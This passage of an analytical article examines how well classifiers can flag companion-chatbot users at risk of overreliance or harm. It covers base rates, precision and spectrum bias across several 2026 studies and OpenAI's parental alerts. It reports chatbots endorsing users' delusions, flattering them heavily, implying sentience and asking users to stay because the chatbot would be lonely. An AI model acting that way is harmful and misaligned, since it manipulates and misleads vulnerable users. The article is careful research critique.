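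The weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. If the same users are flagged every week, 0.15% of a stable user base is flagged over a year, which would suggest a small group with a lasting problem. If different users are flagged each week, the share approaches 8%, which would suggest that many people go through a bad week. OpenAI hasn't said which is closer to the truth.

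At a PPV of one third, responding to individual flags does more good than harm only if the response helps an affected user more than twice as much as it burdens an unaffected one. OpenAI's main response to signs of emotional reliance, such as a user saying they prefer talking to AI, is to train ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people. An unaffected user might find this patronising, but the burden is small, and nobody else learns of it.

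OpenAI reserves stronger responses for more acute dangers. In *Our commitment to community safety*, the company says that people review a limited number of cases and that it notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk to others. It can also alert a parent or trusted contact in some situations. These systems have to be right about a particular person, which is harder than the task Phang and colleagues set their classifiers.

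OpenAI has also started to connect warning signs across conversations, which any test for slowly developing dependence would need to do. The company's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk that ChatGPT can consult in a later chat. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for suicide, self-harm and harm to others, not for emotional reliance.

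In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. These scores rate only the summaries the system wrote, so they don't measure how often it wrote one about a user who was in no danger or missed a user who was in danger.

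## Coding overreliance and harm in companion users' transcripts

OpenAI's figures come from software that labelled conversations nobody read, so they can't show whether the people it counted were worse off. Nguyen and colleagues worked on a far smaller scale but read every conversation themselves. Their coding scheme, the Taxonomy of Relational Risks, records signs of emotional overreliance separately from evidence of harm, which makes it possible to check how often the two occur together.

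The conversations came from participants in *How AI Companionship Develops*, a survey of 303 American adults who used Character.AI or Replika. Participants earned $5 for answering the survey and another $15 for sharing their chat history, which 167 of them did. Nguyen and colleagues excluded 37 people who sent only screenshots, which left 155 transcripts from 130 people. They then removed 41 transcripts as roleplay. The remaining 114 came from 110 people and contained 12,726 user messages.

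Researchers rarely get to see chat histories like these, but the histories have gaps. People who will share theirs for $15 may differ from those who won't, and they may hold back their most intimate conversations. Among the 63 people whose files had usable timestamps, the median history covered only 0.1 days, or about two and a half hours. That is hard to reconcile with *How AI Companionship Develops*, which reports that 139 of the donors shared records spanning more than a month.

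### The roleplay problem

Nguyen and colleagues read the transcripts and excluded 41 that consisted solely of storytelling, because a character who can't live without her lover reveals little about the user writing her. In these transcripts, users took on invented characters, narrated in the third person or spoke for several people at once.

Which transcripts to include is a matter of judgement. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided chats from the same donors into 553 transcripts and kept 145. They excluded conversations in which the user was a narrator or a character disconnected from their real identity, and those that hardly got past greetings. The two teams counted transcripts differently, so their exclusion rates can't be compared directly.

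The first team's filter also missed some fiction. One of the 12 transcripts in which Nguyen and colleagues found harm centres on an invented breakup, with the chatbot playing the user's ex-partner. Another is a short flirtatious scene. In a third, the user mixes flirtatious roleplay with requests for advice about her actual boyfriend, so a filter that keeps or discards whole transcripts cannot remove the roleplay without also removing the requests for advice.

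A platform with millions of users can't sort conversations by hand, so it would need software to recognise roleplay, and that software would make mistakes. If it missed one roleplay transcript in ten, it would miss about four of the 41, nearly as many as the five transcripts in which users sincerely claimed that the chatbot was uniquely important to them. A few misclassified love stories could therefore produce a large share of the flags for exclusive attachment.

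Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar difficulty at Microsoft in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*. They built detectors for risky chatbot behaviour, such as claiming to have a body, and left roleplay out of their training data. When they applied a language model to Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit, it flagged 26.7% of the chatbot's replies for claiming a body. Actions written between asterisks, the usual way to mark stage directions in chat, appeared in 77.1% of the flagged replies and 25.1% of the others. The researchers couldn't tell whether the flagged replies were real claims or roleplay.

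Ignoring roleplay altogether would be a mistake too, because it can itself be the problem. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots. Escapist roleplay was the most common type, with 125 cases, followed by attachment to a chatbot companion with 86 and compulsive questioning with 13. One user spent whole days writing prompts and reading about their characters, and neglected their schoolwork. Reddit posts can't show how common each type is among all users, but they do show that roleplay can take up a lot of a user's time. A platform might do better to ignore what the characters say but still pay attention to how often the user returns to the story, or to remarks the user makes outside it.

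### Fourteen behaviours and 35 harms

Nguyen and colleagues drew the overreliance half of their scheme from 44 earlier papers. That half has 14 codes, each describing a behaviour visible in a user's message. A message can receive several codes.

| Behaviour | What the user does | Times coded | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | Talks about family, health, money or feelings | 608 | 35 |
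| Genuine companion | Treats the chatbot as a friend or partner | 457 | 58 |
| Parasocial trust | Seeks or accepts its advice on personal matters | 201 | 22 |
| Emotional dependence | Turns to it for comfort or relief | 178 | 16 |
| Emotional deference | Lets it judge their feelings or major decisions | 87 | 13 |
| Role distress | Gets upset when it drops its expected role | 42 | 8 |
| Emotional contagion | Changes mood in response to its words | 32 | 9 |
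| Attachment distress | Fears losing it, or fears that it will change | 27 | 2 |
| Identity integration | Describes it as part of who they are | 26 | 3 |
| Distress after conflict | Feels hurt or rejected by it | 24 | 6 |
| Exclusivity claims | Calls it uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 16 | 5 |
| Feeling less alone | Says it fills a gap left by other people | 7 | 4 |
| No need to talk to others | Says it reduces their wish for human company | 5 | 5 |
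| Compulsive return | Keeps coming back despite trying to stop | 1 | 1 |

The harm half has 35 codes, based on 69 papers about people's relationships with each other and with AI. Twenty cover harms to the individual, such as distress, loneliness or loss of autonomy. Ten cover harms to a particular relationship, such as eroded trust, and five cover harms to the user's wider social life, such as isolation or divorce. The coders counted a harm only if the transcript tied it to the chatbot, so misery caused by the chatbot's reply would count, but misery caused by the user's job would not.

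Five of the authors, from computer science and communication, coded the transcripts. Three to five of them read each transcript and labelled it independently. They then reviewed the combined labels, disputed any they disagreed with, and kept those that a majority supported.

The team used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that allows for a varying number of coders, to measure agreement before these discussions. The median was 0.73 for the overreliance codes and 0.78 for the harm codes that could be assessed. The lowest score, 0.53, was for compulsive return. These are respectable figures for such personal material, but the coders had helped to write the scheme and practised using it together, and no clinician took part.

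The team also reports percentage agreement, which doesn't fit well with the alpha values. For exclusivity claims, alpha is 0.71 and raw agreement is 67%, but if two coders agree on only 67% of yes-or-no decisions, alpha can't exceed about 0.34. Perhaps the percentages cover only messages in which at least one coder saw the behaviour. In that case, the coders agreed that most messages contained no exclusivity claim but disagreed fairly often about the ones that might.

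### Overreliance in 72 transcripts, harm in 12

The coders found at least one overreliance behaviour in 72 of the 114 transcripts (63.2%) and harm in 12 (10.5%). If a company tried to find users who were being harmed by flagging everyone who showed any of the 14 behaviours, at most 12 of its 72 flags would be correct.

Nguyen and colleagues don't say how many of the 12 harmful transcripts also contained overreliance, but their published examples show both in at least seven. Flagging overreliance could therefore have caught between seven and 12 of the harmful transcripts.

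| | Both in 12 transcripts | Both in 7 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 12 | 7 |
| False flags | 60 | 65 |
| PPV | 17% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 58% |
| Specificity | 41% | 36% |

Flagging 72 transcripts at random would have found between seven and eight of the harmful ones. The flag is therefore no better than chance at the bottom of the range and only 1.6 times as good at the top.

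The flag performs poorly mainly because the most common behaviours are ordinary uses of a companion app. Sharing one's private life and treating the chatbot as a companion account for 62% of overreliance labels. Few labels match the compulsive or exclusive reliance in the researchers' own definition. The three closest codes (exclusivity claims, no need to talk to others, and compulsive return) together make up 22 of 1,711 labels, or 1.3%. The 63.2% figure therefore better describes the share of conversations with some emotional engagement than the prevalence of overreliance.

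A narrower flag would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people. Exclusivity claims appeared in five transcripts, so a flag based on them could have caught at most five of the 12 harmful ones. The researchers don't report how many of those five were harmful.

The harm figure needs as much caution. Of the 117 harm labels, 67 were for anger, distress, sadness or "negative emotions", a code whose definition includes boredom and frustration. One of the 12 harmful transcripts is a brief chat in which the user and the chatbot didn't share a sense of humour and the user declined to be friends. In another, a man told Replika about his wife's affair and was heartbroken and angry when it responded by asking his name. His distress was serious, but the chatbot contributed to it only by replying clumsily.

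In a much more worrying case, a woman wrote that she didn't want to go on living as she was and had begun to hate herself. Her chatbot had encouraged her to see a therapist, which reminded her that she couldn't afford one. The researchers coded this as a negative emotion linked to the chatbot, although her situation may have contributed more to her distress than the advice did. They used the same code for a woman who discussed her boyfriend's interests with a chatbot and came to regret mocking them, which many people would consider a good outcome.

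Part of the overlap between overreliance and harm also follows from the definitions. Two of the harm codes, "dependency" and "attachment", account for 24 of the 117 labels. The dependency code covers reliance on the chatbot for support or guidance when it becomes excessive or reduces autonomy. This is close to the researchers' description of overreliance, so a message showing emotional dependence could easily receive both labels. The same people assigned both kinds of code while reading the same text, which risks the incorporation bias that affected the Escape study.

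Many serious harms may have gone unrecorded. Thirteen of the 35 harm codes never appeared, including depression, isolation and physical problems such as insomnia. A user can stop seeing friends without mentioning it to a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that their figures reflect what appears in the transcripts, not how common these problems are in people's lives.

The donors had also answered questionnaires about attachment and dependence for *How AI Companionship Develops*, and Chu and colleagues used donors' scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness in their own analysis. Nguyen and colleagues don't report comparing their codes with any of these measures. The comparison wouldn't have replaced a reference standard, but it could have shown whether the 12 people with coded harm were doing worse than the other 98.

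### Twelve of 14 behaviours detected

The team next tested whether software could find the behaviours in individual messages. They ran three openly available language models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, on their own machines to keep the conversations private. Each behaviour had a separate classifier. The prompt gave the model a definition of the behaviour, the message to classify and up to five messages on either side, and the model answered yes or no. Some versions of the prompt also included seven worked examples from other users.

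The researchers scored the classifiers with F1, which combines precision (PPV) and recall (sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A classifier counted as satisfactory if its F1 was at least 0.70 for finding the behaviour and averaged at least 0.80 across finding it and correctly ruling it out. The team chose these thresholds themselves because the task had no established ones.

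At least one version passed for 12 of the 14 behaviours. The best F1 was 0.96 for exclusivity claims and 0.93 for emotional deference. Treating the chatbot as a genuine companion scored exactly 0.70. The researchers suggest that this behaviour is hard to detect because it closely resembles ordinary friendly language.

No version detected "no need to talk to others" or "compulsive return", and most labelled every message "no". These are among the signals companies and parents would most want, because the first suggests withdrawal from other people and the second suggests loss of control. But the coders had found only five examples of the first and one of the second, so the failures are weak evidence about whether software could learn to recognise them. People losing control of their use may also be more likely to show it by coming back than by mentioning it in a message.

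Several of the successes are almost as uncertain. All 27 examples of attachment distress came from two transcripts, so the classifier may have learned how those two people write. "Feeling less alone" got a perfect score, but judging by the results, the test may have contained only two real examples. The team also tried 24 combinations of model, instructions and settings for each behaviour and reported the best, which tends to inflate the score. A live system also couldn't read the next five messages before deciding whether to respond.

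### From one message in five to one in 800

Messages that showed a behaviour also made up a far larger share of the tests than they would on a platform. The researchers included one for every four that didn't show it, so that they could compare rare and common behaviours on equal terms. They warn against treating the resulting precision as an estimate of precision in ordinary use.

*How much* precision falls is easy to calculate. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives a formula for converting precision from a test set to real conditions:

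adjusted precision = (a × TP) / (a × TP + b × FP)

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false flags in the test. The weight a is the behaviour's real base rate divided by its base rate in the test, and b is the same ratio for messages without the behaviour.

If a classifier had 90% precision and 90% recall on a test set of 100 exclusivity claims and 400 other messages, it would find 90 of the claims and wrongly flag ten of the other messages, a false-positive rate of 2.5%. But in the full set of transcripts, only 16 of 12,726 user messages were exclusivity claims, or about one in 800. At the same recall and false-positive rate, the classifier would find about 14 of them and wrongly flag about 318 other messages, so its precision would fall to about 4%.

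This estimate may be too pessimistic. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by choosing half of the negative examples from messages that showed some other overreliance behaviour. Such messages are easy to confuse with exclusivity claims, but they make up less than a tenth of the real transcripts. If all the classifier's false positives came from these messages, it would wrongly flag about 61 messages in the full set instead of 318, and its precision would be about 19%.

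The same calculation works for the common behaviours, using the scores of the best classifier for each. The last two columns estimate precision across all 12,726 messages. The lower estimate assumes that the classifier wrongly flags both kinds of negative example equally often, and the higher estimate assumes that it never wrongly flags ordinary messages.

| Behaviour | Share of user messages | Precision in the test | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
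|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | 4.8% | 79% | 44% | 88% |
| Genuine companion | 3.6% | 63% | 20% | 66% |
| Parasocial trust | 1.6% | 89% | 33% | 75% |
| Emotional dependence | 1.4% | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Exclusivity claims (illustration) | 0.13% | 90% | 4% | 19% |

For the common behaviours, precision could be good or poor, depending on how often the classifiers mistakenly flag ordinary messages. The researchers could find out by running the classifiers on all the messages they had already labelled. Exclusivity claims sound much more like a warning sign, but at least four of every five flags for them would be wrong under either assumption about that error rate.

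The best classifier for exclusivity claims did better than the illustration, with 92% recall and no false alarms. But its scores imply a test with only 12 real claims and 48 other messages. The researchers say they repeated each test with five different sets of negative examples, so the classifier rejected at most 240 messages without a mistake. By the rule of thumb used earlier for proving specificity, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.25%. At that rate, it would raise about 160 false alarms in the full set for 15 correct flags, a precision of 8%.

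Measured precision falls in the same way. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a detector that averaged 95.5% precision on two datasets in which at least 82% of the items were real cases, but only 18.3% on a third, in which 10.5% were. Adjusting for the change in base rate gave an expected precision of 17.7%, so a company that knows its detector's error rates and the true base rate can predict the drop.

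Unfamiliar language can lower precision further. When Akpinar and colleagues moved from artificial conversations to the Replika excerpts, the precision of their simplest detector fell from 76% to 38%. The precision of a two-stage version, in which a language model checked the simple detector's flags, fell only from 86% to 76%. The sample of real flags was small, so these figures are rough, but the second stage seems to have helped substantially.

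These base rates all come from users of companion chatbots. Exclusivity claims would presumably be even rarer on a general assistant, where most messages are about work or homework.

### Waiting for patterns

When behaviours recur or combine, Nguyen and colleagues suggest mild responses matched to the pattern. If a user keeps deferring to the chatbot, it might ask what they think before giving advice. If a user begins to treat the chatbot as their only support, it could encourage them to consider turning to other people. The researchers want stronger evidence for more intrusive responses, and say automated detection alone should never justify a drastic one.

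This is consistent with the flags being weak, but there is some evidence that certain behaviours indicate harm better than others. For every 100 messages coded as emotional deference, the researchers counted about 23 pairings with a harm code. The figure was 14 for emotional dependence, ten for parasocial trust, six for treating the chatbot as a companion and four for sharing one's private life. A company looking for signs of harm would do better to look for users who defer to the chatbot's judgement than for users who confide in it. However, a handful of people supplied most of the published examples, and some of the pairings occur because the definitions overlap.

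The study did not test whether recurring or combined behaviours could flag harm. The researchers read the 12 harmful transcripts closely and saw dependence, deference and distress intertwined. They describe no similar reading of the 60 or more transcripts that contained overreliance but no harm. If the same combinations were just as common in those transcripts, they would not distinguish the two groups.

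Differences in transcript length make the comparison harder. Someone who writes thousands of messages has more chances to repeat any behaviour and to express an adverse emotion. In this study, five transcripts contained 61% of all messages coded for overreliance, while the typical transcript with any such messages had only four. A flag for recurring behaviour could therefore pick out the people who write the most.

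False flags also recur within a transcript. The average transcript had about 112 user messages. With a false-positive rate of 2.5% and independent errors, about half of transcripts that long would contain three or more false flags for the same behaviour. A rule based on the share of messages flagged, or on flags spread over several weeks, would be more reliable than a simple count. But this dataset offers little evidence about patterns over weeks, because so many of the histories covered only a few hours.

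The researchers could use existing labels for a first test by defining a pattern, such as repeated deference combined with distress, and counting how many harmful and harmless transcripts contain it. The estimate would be imprecise. If the pattern flagged 20 transcripts and eight were harmful, the PPV would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 64%. This would still test the proposal more fairly than looking only at the harmful cases. A larger study could then follow users over time to see whether the pattern comes before the harm.

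Akpinar and colleagues found that chatbots tend to repeat risky behaviour. In 705 conversations from a study of delusions, a chatbot that had just shown one of these behaviours was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to show it again in its next reply. The researchers didn't test whether this repetition led to harm, and they warn against using their detectors to judge individual users.

Their approach still has a practical advantage. One behaviour they look for is a chatbot asking the user to stay because it would be lonely. A company can train its chatbot to stop doing that without first deciding which users are too attached, and wrongly flagging a reply doesn't mislabel a user.

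## Chat logs of people who say they were harmed, and of everyone else

Nguyen and colleagues found harm in only 12 transcripts, and in some of those it was slight. Researchers who want stronger evidence can examine the chats of people who already report serious harm, or search a company's whole traffic for signs of trouble. In 2026, one team took each approach, but neither study is enough to work out how often a flag would be right.

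### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed the chat histories of 19 people who, by their own account or a relative's, were psychologically harmed by a chatbot. Some answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for such people. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Others came to believe that they could see into the future or had invented a way to travel faster than light. Two of the 19 account for nearly half of the messages.

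The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes for what users and chatbots did. A language model then scored each message from 0 to 10 against each code. A message counted as matching a code if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for the codes about harm and a few others.

| Pattern | Average share of that side's messages | Participants with at least five such messages |
|---|---|---|
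| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65% | 19 |
| Chatbot finds grand significance in the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 19 |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 18 |
| User treats the chatbot as a person | 18.7% | 19 |
| User expresses a delusional belief | 15.5% | 18 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 15 |
| User expresses isolation | 1.6% | 16 |
| User expresses suicidal thoughts | under 0.1% | 3 |

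Suicidal thoughts are the most alarming signal and also the rarest. The researchers confirmed only 69 messages that expressed them, so a flag that required five such messages per person would have found three of these 19 people. Isolation came up in most chat histories but in few messages, so a company that checked only a handful of chats per user would often miss it.

Delusions are common in the table partly because the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) found delusions in 55% of a broader collection of 185 reports from users and their relatives. A search for delusional messages would therefore miss many people who say a chatbot harmed their mental health.

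Moore and colleagues also measured how much of a conversation remained after each kind of message, comparing messages at the same relative point, such as halfway through. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer.

Comparing messages at the same relative point in their conversations mostly compares the total length of those conversations. At the halfway point, 500 messages remain in a 1,000-message conversation and 50 in a 100-message one. Romance may be more common in long conversations because it has more time to develop, or because the most romantic users also write the most, rather than because it keeps people talking. The researchers acknowledge that they found correlations, not causes.

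Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, nearly twice the users' rate. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a statistical analysis of the same logs, found that a model in which the user and chatbot influence each other fits much better than one in which only the user influences the chatbot. This supports Akpinar and colleagues' approach of looking for problems in the chatbot's replies.

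### How many ordinary users show the same pattern

All 19 participants in Moore and colleagues' study received a lot of praise from a chatbot, but so do many people who ask one to check a cover letter. The study had no comparison group. The researchers state that their codes describe what happened to these users and can't distinguish delusional chats from others.

Suppose 100 of a platform's 100,000 users have come to harm, and 80 of those 100 show some pattern, such as telling the chatbot that it is conscious. How useful the pattern is as a flag depends on how many of the other 99,900 users show it too.

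| Share of ordinary users who show the pattern | Harmed users flagged | Ordinary users flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 49,950 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 80 | about 500 | 14% |
| 0.05% | 80 | about 50 | 62% |

If 5% of ordinary users show the pattern, there are 62 false flags for every correct one, even though the pattern is 16 times as common among harmed users. A study of known cases provides only the share of harmed users who show the pattern, which is 80% in every row.

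### A week of ordinary Claude conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, can study ordinary users on a scale that outside researchers can't. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for signs that the chatbot might disempower people, that is, lead them to believe false things, adopt value judgements that aren't their own or act against their values. To protect users' privacy, only software read the conversations.

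A small language model first discarded the 93% of conversations that seemed irrelevant. A larger one then rated the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. Three scales covered the potential for disempowerment, and the rest covered "amplifying factors", which might make disempowerment more likely but aren't disempowerment themselves. On the attachment scale, mild meant a pleasant routine. A typical moderate statement was "you understand me better than anyone", and a typical severe one was "I don't know who I am without you".

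| Scale | What a moderate or severe rating means | Conversations | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot validates doubtful or delusional beliefs | 7,200 | 0.48% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user lets it decide what is right or wrong | 7,883 | 0.53% |
| Action distortion | The user hands over significant personal decisions | 13,172 | 0.88% |
| Attachment | The user has a strong bond that replaces human ones | 4,150 | 0.28% |
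| Reliance and dependency | The user struggles to function without it | 3,850 | 0.26% |
| Vulnerability | The user is in acute distress or a major life disruption | 31,222 | 2.1% |

A fourth amplifying factor, treating the chatbot as an authority over oneself, was much rarer. Severe ratings were rare on every scale. Severe vulnerability was the most common, appearing in about one conversation in 300, while severe reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

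The rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. A company could therefore improve the PPV of a flag by applying it only to personal conversations, where the base rate is higher. But it would then miss people who become dependent through work or study.

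Conversations rated higher for attachment, or for any of the other amplifying factors, were also more likely to show potential for disempowerment. This is some evidence that attachment is worth watching. But the same model produced all the ratings from the same text, so a dramatic conversation could score highly on every scale even if the conditions are unrelated.

### Checking the ratings, and looking for actual harm

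To test the larger model, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Even an error of one level can matter, because rating a mild case as moderate adds a false case to the table.

Fifty conversations are also far too few to test for rare errors. Even if none of them had produced a false alarm for attachment, the true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 6%. The model found moderate or severe attachment in only 0.28% of the sample, so a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would make most of those ratings wrong. Some mistakes are visible in the published summaries, where the software often reported that users were submitting to Claude when they had told Claude to call them "master".

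The researchers tested the small screening model more thoroughly. They ran the full ratings on 5,000 conversations, including those it would have discarded, which guards against verification bias. They found that it would have dropped about 12% of the moderate or severe cases. But users had chosen to rate these conversations, and the screener kept 22% of them, compared with 7% of ordinary traffic, so it may miss a different share of cases in everyday use.

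For evidence of actual harm, the software looked for users who had acted on a false belief or who regretted something they had done on Claude's advice. It found signs of acting on a false belief in about 720 conversations (0.048%) and signs of regret in about 270 (0.018%). Some users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then told Claude things like "it wasn't me". The researchers tested this part of the software on only a handful of examples.

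Sharma and colleagues could recognise harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. If someone sent a message on Monday and lost a friend over it on Thursday, the conversation would usually contain no sign of the loss. They therefore regard their figures as a probable lower bound. Most of the users who had adopted a false belief went on believing it. In a separate set of conversations rated by users, the conversations with signs of an adopted false belief received more approval than average, so complaints and poor ratings would be a bad way to find these people.

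The study therefore gives no sensitivity for harm, because nobody knows how many of the other users came to harm. It can't give a PPV either, because nobody asked the people behind the 4,150 attached conversations whether they had been harmed. It also doesn't show how many people were attached, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately, so the 4,150 conversations could come from 4,000 people or from a few hundred who wrote every day.

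### Spectrum bias

Combining the two designs, by taking sensitivity from the known cases and the false-alarm rate from ordinary traffic, is likely to exaggerate a test's accuracy. People who join a support group or speak to a journalist tend to have suffered unusually severe harm, and a test usually performs better on extreme cases than on mild or early ones. Epidemiologists call this problem spectrum bias.

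Suppose that 100 users have come to some harm. Ten are in crisis, and a classifier catches nine of them. Another 30 have clear problems, and it catches 15. The other 60 are just beginning to withdraw from other people, and it catches 12. The classifier's sensitivity would be 90% in an evaluation that used only people in crisis, but it is 36% across all 100.

The choice of unaffected people for comparison matters just as much. Almost any emotional language will distinguish a user with delusions from an accountant who asks about spreadsheets. A classifier is most likely to mistakenly flag contented users of companion chatbots and people who enjoy mystical speculation, so a fair comparison group has to include plenty of them.

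The French gambling model that did far worse on moderate-risk players than on problem gamblers is one example of the effect. The choice of examples also affected Moore and colleagues' test results. Half of their 560 messages were ones the software had already picked out, and the other half were random. Across all 560, the software found 96% of the messages that human raters had marked, with a precision of 61%. On the random half, it found 76%, with a precision of 39%. The share found was higher across the whole test because the software could hardly miss messages it had already picked out. Precision was lower on the random half because the behaviours were rarer there.

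Spectrum bias is especially serious for an early warning system. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Compulsive use, poor sleep and withdrawal from other people may come first. A classifier trained on fully developed delusions might flag users only after the best time to help has passed.

Moore and colleagues' data could help test this. For 11 of the 19 participants, the dated history covers at least 346 days. Researchers could estimate when each person's delusions began and see whether a classifier detects anything unusual in the weeks before.

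### Joining logs to a measure of mental health

A better approach is to collect people's chats and ask about their lives at the same time. Fang and colleagues did this in a randomised trial of ChatGPT, which covered a month of mostly light use. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) used people's own histories, which typically covered 13 months.

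In one study, 766 regular ChatGPT users in the US, the UK and Canada shared 187,093 conversations and completed the PHQ-8, a standard questionnaire about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. Of these users, 195 scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate symptoms.

| Measure | PHQ-8 below 10 | PHQ-8 of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per person (median) | 106 | 101 |
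| Conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Conversations showing loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Conversations showing sustained self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The number of conversations was about the same in both groups, which is more evidence against treating the amount of use as a signal. The differences in night-time use and talk of loneliness were statistically significant, but the groups overlapped so much that none of these measures would identify individuals well. If the shares of night-time chats followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with more severe symptoms would have a higher share than a randomly chosen person from the other group only about 60% of the time.

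The researchers then tried to predict each person's group from the words in their chats. The best model had an AUC of 0.591, only a little better than guessing. It identified 48.7% of the people with higher scores, and 34.1% of the people it flagged had higher scores. That works out to about 279 people flagged, 95 of them correctly. Flagging 279 people at random would have found 71. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the model is too weak for screening.

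A modern language model might do better than the best model, which used only counts of certain types of word, because it could read the conversations and follow how they change. However, more than a quarter of participants had higher scores. If only 5% had, only 7% of the people the word-count model flagged would have had higher scores.

Depression is also not the same as harm from a chatbot. A depressed person who talks to ChatGPT at night may be getting worse because of it, or may be getting help when nobody else is awake. Sehgal and colleagues measured symptoms only once, so they can't tell which is happening.

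*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) has the same limitation. It combines a well-being survey of 1,131 Character.AI users with 464,687 messages from the 237 who shared their chats, but the survey took place only once.

### Following people over time

*Living with AI Companions* did follow people for a year, but it measured their use of Character.AI by survey, not from logs. Its results are discouraging for anyone hoping to predict harm far ahead. After the researchers controlled for initial well-being and later chatbot use, the intensity of people's initial use had no clear direct link to their well-being a year later. There was a statistically significant but tiny indirect link through continued heavy use. Initial use that was one standard deviation more intense went with later well-being that was 0.03 standard deviations lower. Because the researchers measured later use and later well-being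 in the same survey, this link may reflect unhappy people turning to chatbots rather than chatbot use making people unhappy.

Shorter studies have collected both chats and repeated surveys. *How AI Companionship Develops* had participants talk to a research chatbot once a week for a month and answer questions after each session. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* surveyed people several times over three weeks and collected the Replika chats of those who agreed at the end to share them. These studies show that collecting both is practical, but a few weeks with an assigned chatbot can't reveal much about relationships that develop over months.

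Clinical records offer a more independent measure of harm. Olsen and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, reviewed psychiatric case notes and identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The notes contain a clinician's judgement but not the chats. They also depend on clinicians asking about chatbots, which *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* recommends they start doing.

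Access to chats is the main obstacle. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that wants to find early warning signs. Because conversations are usually private, the team is working with court documents and simulated users.

### A study that would supply the missing numbers

As a useful first step, Sehgal and colleagues could run the software published by Moore and colleagues on their own 766 histories, if the participants' consent allows, to see how many ordinary users show each pattern. This would need no new participants. If 38 users showed a pattern, the rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.6% to 6.7%. That would be precise enough to rule out many patterns as flags, but it would not measure mild or early harm.

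Measuring sensitivity and PPV would take a much larger study. A chatbot company could ask a random sample of its users to let independent researchers link their chats to surveys and, where possible, medical records. Participants would answer questions about their sleep, work, friendships and mood at the start and every few months for a year. Clinicians who didn't know whom the classifier had flagged would then interview some of the participants and judge whether the chatbot had harmed them.

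Suppose 100,000 people take part and 500 come to harm during the year. The classifier flags 300 of those 500, along with 1,990 people who were not harmed. Researchers who interviewed 500 of the flagged users would find about 65 real cases, a PPV of 13%, plus or minus three percentage points.

Sensitivity would be harder to estimate. The 200 missed cases would be scattered among 97,710 unflagged people, so interviewing a random sample of 2,000 unflagged people would find only about four missed cases. With so few, the estimate of sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 85%, even though the true figure is 60%.

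The surveys would help here, because they could reveal people whose lives were getting worse but whose messages looked normal. If the 4,000 unflagged people with the most worrying answers included 160 of the missed cases, interviewing 2,000 of those people would find about 80 of the cases. The researchers would still need to interview a smaller random sample of everyone else and weight the results to account for the different sampling rates.

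The researchers should ask for consent to share chats at the start, since people who have had a bad experience may refuse at the end. They should also record whether each flag came before or after the harm, because a late flag may be accurate but of little use. They would have to step in if someone was in immediate danger, which would affect some of the outcomes they were trying to measure. For less urgent flags, they could also test a mild response, such as encouraging the user to contact a friend, by giving it to a randomly chosen half of those users.

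## ChatGPT's alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI can already tell a parent or friend if its software flags a ChatGPT user and human reviewers think the user may be in serious danger. The company has not published error rates for these flags.

### How the alerts work

OpenAI launched its alerts to parents in September 2025. A parent and a teenager first link their ChatGPT accounts, with one sending an invitation and the other accepting it. Software then looks for signs in the teenager's chats that they may be thinking about harming themselves. If it finds any, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) acknowledges that the company will sometimes raise an alarm when there is no danger, and argues that this is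 better than staying silent.

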